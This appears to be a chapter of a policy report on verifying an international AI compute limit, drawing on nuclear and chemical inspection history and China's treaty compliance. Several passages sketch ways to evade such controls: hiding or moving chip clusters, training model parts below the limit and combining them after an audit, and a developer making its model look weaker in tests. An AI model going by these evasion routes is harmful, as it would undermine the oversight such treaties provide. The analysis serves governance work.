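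The two explanations call for different remedies. A ruler who is bluffing his neighbours may need protection from them before he will admit weakness. If he instead fears punishment for past lies, he needs a safe way to confess. Suppose that confessing would do a government 4 units of harm, and that staying silent carries a 30% chance of a discovery that would do 10 units. Silence then does 3 units of harm on average, so the government keeps lying. An amnesty that reduced the harm from confessing to 2 units would make confessing the better choice.

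Under a compute limit, an honest government that scrapped old chips without witnesses could end up in Iraq's position. Inspectors would see the shortfall in its records but could not tell whether it had destroyed the chips or hidden them. To confirm destruction, they would have to record the serial numbers and watch the chips being destroyed.

### What compliance earned

Libya secretly bought centrifuges and bomb designs from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Its officials began secret talks with the United States and Britain in March 2003. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December the country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced his weapons programmes. American, British and IAEA teams removed or secured the nuclear equipment within months. The United States lifted most sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations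 in 2006.

In 2011, NATO aircraft intervened in an uprising against Gaddafi, and rebels killed him that October. Earlier that year, North Korea's foreign ministry had said that the United States persuaded Libya to disarm so that it could attack. That reading is doubtful, because the revolt began inside Libya, Gaddafi had been far from having a bomb, and giving up the nuclear programme had brought him several years of trade and diplomacy. He had also cheated on the chemical part of the deal, since the new government found mustard gas he had never declared. But other dictators could still conclude, as North Korea did, that disarming left Libya open to attack.

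Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors stayed at the site for eight years and verified the freeze. The first new reactor was due in 2003, but builders did not pour its first concrete until August 2002. North Korea held 17 rounds of technical talks with the IAEA, but these did not resolve the main questions about its past nuclear work.

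In October 2002 the United States said North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied. The consortium building the reactors suspended oil shipments, and by the end of December North Korea had cut the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant, which proved it had pursued the technology but did not show how far it had got by 2002.

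The dispute over enrichment ended a freeze that had stopped plutonium production, the more immediate danger. A compute limit could collapse the same way if a dispute over a few thousand hidden chips freed a government to use all its declared ones.

### The Iran deal and the attacks

Iran had concealed its enrichment work for years before an exiled opposition group revealed the site at Natanz in 2002. The same group later claimed to have found two more enrichment sites, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organisation. In 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building another plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

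In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in bombs, and to keep only a small stockpile. The Security Council asked the IAEA to verify the limits for as long as they applied and to report any reasonable concerns at any time (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The IAEA regularly reported that Iran was within the main limits, except on two occasions in 2016 when Iran slightly exceeded its heavy water limit and then corrected the excess.

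President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step, and in 2021 began enriching uranium to 60%. Even while it kept to the limits, Iran was not honest about its earlier nuclear work, and it never satisfactorily explained uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites.

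On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's governors found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in 20 years. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that day, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked Iran before they could go, and the United States later joined the 12-day war. UN News (2025) reported that Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA.

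Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on a way to resume inspections. Later that month, Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended. In November, the IAEA's governors demanded information and access, and Iran declared the September agreement terminated, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

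Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. By November 2026, they still could not locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026). By the IAEA's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that inspectors have visited the Bushehr power plant but none of the other facilities. The IAEA's governors referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and the missing information does not prove that it has diverted the uranium to make one.

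The strikes damaged Iran's known plants, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that there was no sign that Iran had tried to rebuild them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. But the attacks also ended the inspections that kept track of the uranium. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action. It also says a $20 million American reward for information could encourage inspectors to spy. Both attacks followed IAEA findings, which makes Iran's suspicion easier to understand but does not show that inspectors helped plan the attacks.

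Iran may have moved its uranium before it was bombed, whereas bombing a data centre would destroy chips. But a government could still have spare chips elsewhere or copies of a trained model, and inspectors would find these harder to trace if the attack ended their access.

The threat of an attack encourages compliance only if complying makes an attack less likely. In the earlier example, success was worth 10, discovery meant a loss of 10, and a 21% yearly chance of detection was enough to deter a three-year project. If a ruler instead expects a 50% chance of suffering the same loss even when he complies, and a successful project would protect him, complying is worth 5 less. Relative to complying, the gain from success rises to 15 and the loss from discovery falls to 5, so deterring him takes a 37% yearly chance of detection.

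Saddam, Gaddafi and Khamenei all died after foreign attacks, and Assad fled to Russia. The Kim family, which built a bomb, still rules North Korea. But North Korea also had artillery within range of Seoul and a treaty with China, so the bomb may not be the only reason the family is still in power. From Iran's experience, one ruler might conclude that it is dangerous to start a weapons programme, and another that it is dangerous to stop before finishing one.

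### Hidden chips in a small state

A small dictatorship might host secret chips for money or as a favour to a more powerful country. If it depended on foreign trade and protection, other states could press it to admit inspectors, as they pressed Iraq and Syria. Inspectors could look for buildings with a larger electricity supply than their stated purpose requires, which was a clue in Iraq.

Inspectors would have less time to catch a government moving chips than they had to catch Iraq moving its enrichment equipment, which took nearly a hundred vehicles. Servers holding 10,000 H100s would weigh about 160 tonnes and might fit on ten lorries. If guards delayed inspectors for three days, as they did in Iraq, those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days, leaving a day to copy the model and start loading the lorries. Chips also leave none of the radioactive traces that helped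 inspectors in North Korea and Iran. The wiring and cooling equipment would suggest that a data centre had been there, but wouldn't show what its chips had computed.

A great power could also shield a client state from inspectors. In January 2026, four months before inspectors found Syria's hidden bombs, Russia accused the OPCW of fabricating evidence, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. A small country hosting chips would have little protection if the United States and China both wanted to enforce a compute limit, but if one of them was secretly using the chips, it would have a reason to delay the inspection.

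A dictator hosting a rented cluster would seldom have Saddam's reason for ambiguity, because the cluster would frighten neighbours much less than poison gas. He would also have less reason to fear Gaddafi's fate, because giving up the chips would leave his existing defences intact. Like the Gulf monarchies, he would have reason to comply in order to get new chips. If an exporter withheld those chips from a government that had complied, other host governments would have less reason to comply too.

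### Why China is different

Nobody could impose inspections like Iraq's on China without defeating it in a war, and China has nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto. North Korea kept inspectors out of two buildings even before it had a bomb, and China could refuse access to far more.

China also has little need to bluff about chips to prevent an invasion, because its nuclear weapons already deter one. A compute limit would leave those weapons in place, so Gaddafi's death is a poor guide to what China would risk by signing. China might still conceal its chip count to protect its bargaining position, but that motive differs from Saddam's fear of appearing defenceless.

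The end of the Iran deal is more relevant. China helped negotiate the deal, and the United States later restored sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the main limits. If the United States offered to lift its chip controls in return for Chinese restraint, China would have good reason to insist on receiving the chips before giving up anything it could not quickly rebuild.

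## China's record, and the gap between Beijing and its provinces

China has kept some promises under regular foreign inspection, broken others, and openly refused to make the kind that most resembles a compute limit. Many Americans wrongly believe that China always breaks its word, so Washington would have its own doubts about such a bargain. The Chinese government is also wrong to claim the opposite. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office (2025) counts more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties that China has signed or ratified, and says that China strictly complies with them.

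### Exports, inspections and a suspected test

China's clearest breaches involve weapons exports. Most experts believe China gave Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. That broke no treaty, because China did not join the NPT until 1992. But in 1995 a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, a centrifuge part, to a Pakistani laboratory that international inspectors could not visit. The Clinton administration decided it could not show that leaders in Beijing had knowingly approved the sale. It imposed no sanctions after China promised in 1996 not to assist such facilities.

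Missile exports followed a similar course. In 1992 China promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports. The United States concluded that China was still supplying Pakistan with missile parts, and imposed sanctions in 1993. Beijing denied breaking its promise, but made firmer promises in 1994 and 2000 and published export rules for missile technology in 2002. American sanctions on Chinese companies continued, but increasingly for sales of parts and materials rather than whole missiles.

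China's record on chemical weapons is better. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, about 25 a year. The State Council Information Office says no other country has received as many. Of these inspections, 508 were at civilian industrial sites, which is the best evidence that Beijing can routinely let foreign inspectors into ordinary Chinese companies. But the inspectors were visiting sites that China had declared, and the US government's remaining doubts concern military research. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a 2024 US claim that China's military had studied marine toxins in ways that raise questions about China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

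The accusation about nuclear testing is harder to judge. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it, and it is still not in force. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of muffling such tests in large underground cavities. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the ban. President Trump had promised in October 2025 to resume American testing, and Beijing called the charge a pretext for doing so.

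The evidence for the alleged Chinese nuclear test is thin. CTBTO (2026), which runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, confirmed two very small tremors 12 seconds apart. It said that its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, that these events were far smaller, and that the data could not show what had caused them. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) places the CTBTO's coordinates well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site. A Norwegian seismologist told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the signal was consistent with an explosion, but that only one station had recorded it and it could still have been natural. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, notes that the US government's annual compliance reports had never listed the event.

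None of this rules out a Chinese test. A cavity in hard rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-tonne test might look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes. The treaty would let inspectors visit the site, but only once it is in force. American officials also complain that China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada (Associated Press, *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). The two governments have since discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, October 2026). Without similar visits to computing sites, a dispute over a suspected training run on a small cluster would also go unresolved.

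### Refusing numbers and rejecting rulings

China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons. In February 2026, its ambassador to disarmament talks in Geneva called it "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" to demand that China negotiate alongside the United States and Russia. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia, according to estimates in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. Beijing wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first and says it will join talks "when conditions are ripe".

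Beijing promises only to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. The promise sets no number, so China could double its arsenal without breaking it. The US government says that China had fewer than 300 warheads in 2020 and has more than 600 now. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that American intelligence also alleges that China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases.

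The American lead over China in warheads, about eight to one, is close to the ten-to-one lead in compute that *AI 2040* assumes before its deal. Beijing would probably argue, as it has with warheads, that the leader in chips should cut first. Its refusals to sign are mildly reassuring about its honesty, since a government that planned to cheat would have less reason to refuse. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the ban on germ weapons while preparing to break it.

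How China responds to an international ruling depends on what it would lose by complying. In 2014 it lost a World Trade Organization (WTO) case over its limits on rare-earth exports, and the next year it abolished the quotas and duties. After it lost a case over electronic payments in 2012, it changed its rules but did not license American Express to clear payments until 2020. Beijing says it has kept its WTO commitments, but the US government says China often changes the disputed rule and keeps favouring its own companies in other ways. The United States has also defied rulings, including a 2022 ruling against its steel tariffs.

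In 2016, a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was about sovereignty, which the convention does not cover. The tribunal rejected that argument. The convention makes such rulings binding, but Beijing called this one null and void, and Chinese ships have continued to obstruct Philippine vessels. The United States likewise refused to comply when it lost a case to Nicaragua at the International Court of Justice in 1986.

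| Commitment | What keeping it costs China | Who can check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on weapons exports | Sales, and influence in Pakistan | Foreign intelligence | Breaches in the 1990s, then tighter rules |
| Chemical weapons ban | Little, if it has none | Inspectors at declared sites | Inspections accepted, some American doubts |
| Nuclear test ban | Less certainty about new warheads | Distant seismic stations | Accused, unproven |
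| WTO rulings | Protection for some industries | Trading partners | Mostly kept, sometimes late or narrowly |
| South China Sea award | A claim to resources and control | Ships and satellites | Openly rejected |
| Numerical nuclear limits | Staying behind the United States | Nobody yet | Refused |

Beijing has usually refused openly to accept limits that would affect its security. This suggests it would be more likely to reject a demanding compute limit than to sign one and cheat, but the evidence is weak because China has rarely signed limits that affect its security.

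### The banned gas that came back

A government that wants to comply can still fail if its companies don't comply. The best-measured Chinese example involves CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas once used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010, and China reported that it had. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang 2024) traces what happened next.

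In May 2018 scientists reported that atmospheric CFC-11 had been falling only half as fast since 2013 as in the decade before. They calculated that someone was emitting about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, probably in East Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then made undercover enquiries among Chinese foam makers. It obtained evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces, and executives described using the gas as common practice, according to its *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*. The companies had a commercial motive, because China had tightened its standards for building insulation in 2012 and in 2013 had begun to phase out the legal substitute for CFC-11, which made the substitute more expensive.

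Air monitoring confirmed much of this without anyone entering China. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of how winds carry the gas. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The measurements could not show which industry was responsible, and few stations cover the other regions where emissions might have risen.

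At a treaty meeting in July 2018, Beijing's delegation at first complained of "baseless accusations" and said that officials had found no evidence at nine of the 19 companies EIA had named. Over the next three months, inspectors checked 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 at ten and discovered two illegal production sites. In November, China told the other parties that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It ran a second national campaign in 2019, gave inspectors portable detectors and offered rewards to informants. It also invited EIA to discuss enforcement.

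By 2019 CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year, to around 5,000, slightly below their level before the rise. Some of the gas still leaks from old foam, and foam made during the rise may hold up to an additional 112,000 tonnes, which will escape slowly. Beijing may not deserve all the credit for the fall, because emissions of related chemicals had begun to drop a year or two earlier, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 and 2018.

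### What Beijing knew

No public evidence shows that leaders in Beijing ordered or approved CFC-11 production, and they had no obvious reason to. According to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*, China was the largest recipient of money from the treaty's fund, and financial penalties came up as a possibility at the 2018 meeting.

But regulators did know that some companies were breaking the ban. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou 2019), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported that Chinese authorities found 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes of it between 2010 and mid-2018. The 29.9 tonnes from the two sites found later in 2018 bring the total to about 114 tonnes, less than 2% of the extra gas that eastern China was emitting in a single year. The regulators either had no idea of the scale or did not try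 hard to find out.

Yang favours the innocent explanation. Inspectors often visit the 50 or so companies that legally produce ozone-depleting chemicals in China. But the foam industry is made up of many small firms, and the banned gas was hidden in ready-mixed ingredients that inspectors had no equipment to test. Nobody had expected companies to go back to a chemical they had abandoned.

Some local officials seem to have known more. According to the trade publication Cooling Post, one company's representative told EIA investigators that when the city's environmental bureau planned an inspection, local officers would call and tell him to shut the factory. This is one man's account, but similar things have happened in other industries.

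Beijing writes the rules and local governments enforce most of them. Local leaders have long depended on growth and investment for promotion, so closing a profitable factory can harm their careers, while its pollution may drift into another province. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong reported too little pollution, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement. These practices changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Most of the rise in CFC-11 came from the same two provinces.

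### AI companies with local protectors

A compute limit would give Chinese officials similar reasons to protect violators. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit the most powerful AI models for 20 years. Each country would have a regulator, independent of politicians, that licensed large models and could stop training runs or dissolve companies. In 2025 a red-team exercise looked for weaknesses in how the proposal would work under Chinese politics. The exercise identified the danger that China would have less reason to comply once it made its own chips, as well as several problems inside the country.

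No Chinese regulator is independent of the Party. Officials enforce the existing AI rules in campaigns that follow political priorities, and unevenly between campaigns. Under pressure, a regulator might overlook a training run whose size the developer had understated, then accept a test in which the developer had made its model look weaker than it was. Each concession could be so small that the regulator might not notice how far the developer had strayed from the rules. But dependence on the Party can also make enforcement fast. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder had publicly criticised them.

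Local governments would also want to protect favoured companies. Officials in Anhui are proud of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou, one of China's poorer provinces, has relied on data centres for much of its development. Officials in either province could help a company prepare its safety reports, delay an inspection, or warn the company that inspectors were coming.

Companies might also find ways around the rules. A developer could train several parts of a model below the limit, some of them on smuggled chips, and combine them after an audit, though it is unclear how well the combined model would work. This could happen in any country, but Chinese technology companies compete fiercely, face weaker legal liability than Western ones and often have weak internal oversight. The shopping company Pinduoduo, for example, released apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to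 collect users' data and interfere with competitors' apps.

The foam case suggests that local protection would matter most for small clusters of chips. Chinese regulators controlled the 50 legal producers of the chemicals fairly well but lost track of the many small users. With AI, a few factories make the chips, and Beijing could watch them closely if it wanted to. It could probably also keep track of data centres with tens of thousands of chips. Clusters of a few dozen or a few hundred chips would be more like the foam workshops, and the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit would require Beijing to find them all.

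Outsiders would also lack the kind of evidence that made China's CFC-11 emissions so hard to deny in 2018. The gas drifts across borders, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could estimate Chinese emissions and see whether enforcement was working. A training run releases nothing that foreigners could measure in the same way.

### Where central control works

China has regulated civil nuclear power more successfully. Its nuclear regulators are not independent either, but they have the necessary expertise, and the IAEA inspects some facilities alongside them. The red-team exercise suggests that an AI treaty should copy this by requiring competence and outside checks instead of independence that the Party would never grant.

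Nuclear power is an easier case, though. A few state-owned companies run all the reactors, and an accident would be a national disaster that no provincial governor could hide. The IAEA also has less power in China than in most countries. China is one of the five states the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors may visit only the facilities China has offered to open.

The Party also has a means of control through the committees it runs inside companies and research institutes. Some research links greater involvement by Party members to more openness in food safety regulation. Party committees in AI companies could likewise tell Beijing about violations that local officials were concealing, making it easier to stop those Beijing opposed. But the committees answer to the same leaders who would approve a covert project, so they would also make it easier for Beijing to organise and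 conceal a breach it wanted.

### Ordered or merely tolerated

The other parties to a compute limit would therefore need to know whether Beijing had ordered a breach. Suppose that 200 Chinese companies, universities and local agencies had enough chips to break the limit, and that each had a 1% chance each year of doing so against Beijing's wishes. The chance of at least one breach in any year would be 87%. A treaty that ended at the first violation would soon collapse, even if Xi wanted to keep it.

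However, a treaty that excused every local breach would give Beijing an easy defence. If it could pass off half of its discovered projects as the work of rogue companies, those would go unpunished, and the chance of detection would have to be twice as high to deter it. In the ring magnet case, for example, the state owned the seller, but Washington could not prove what China's leaders had known, so China escaped punishment in return for a new promise.

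Inspectors could look for signs of who was responsible. The entries below are judgements, and no single sign would be conclusive.

| Evidence | Suggests a tolerated breach | Suggests an ordered breach |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Hundreds of chips | Tens of thousands of chips |
| Source of the chips | Smugglers or resale | Diverted from a monitored factory |
| Operator | A company seeking profit | The army or a state laboratory |
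| Beijing's response | Opens the site within days | Delays while equipment disappears |
| The following years | Similar cases become rarer | Similar cases continue |

Beijing's response would be the most useful sign, because a treaty can specify that response in advance. The treaty could require Beijing to switch off the suspected chips within a day and admit foreign inspectors alongside its own, without warning the province and before anyone had settled who was to blame. In the CFC-11 case, more than a year passed between the first accusations and the end of the second campaign, and a training run could finish long before that. The treaty could also offer equipment and training to local regulators, which would let foreigners observe them without openly accusing them.

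A prompt response would not prove Beijing's innocence. Beijing could shut down a small project to protect a larger one, or prosecute a local official who had obeyed orders. Leaders could also avoid asking what a useful company was doing, so that they could truthfully say they had not known.

To discourage such deliberate ignorance, the treaty could penalize a country for any breach on its territory, whoever was responsible. If foreign inspectors found a hidden cluster, China might have to shut down two declared chips for every chip in it. If Beijing found the cluster first and reported it, China would lose only the hidden chips. This would give Beijing a reason to search the provinces, and the other parties could apply the rule without accusing Xi of lying. But with an 11% chance of discovery, the average penalty would be only about a fifth of a declared chip for each hidden one. That might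 make Beijing regulate more carefully, but it would not deter Beijing from running a secret project of its own.
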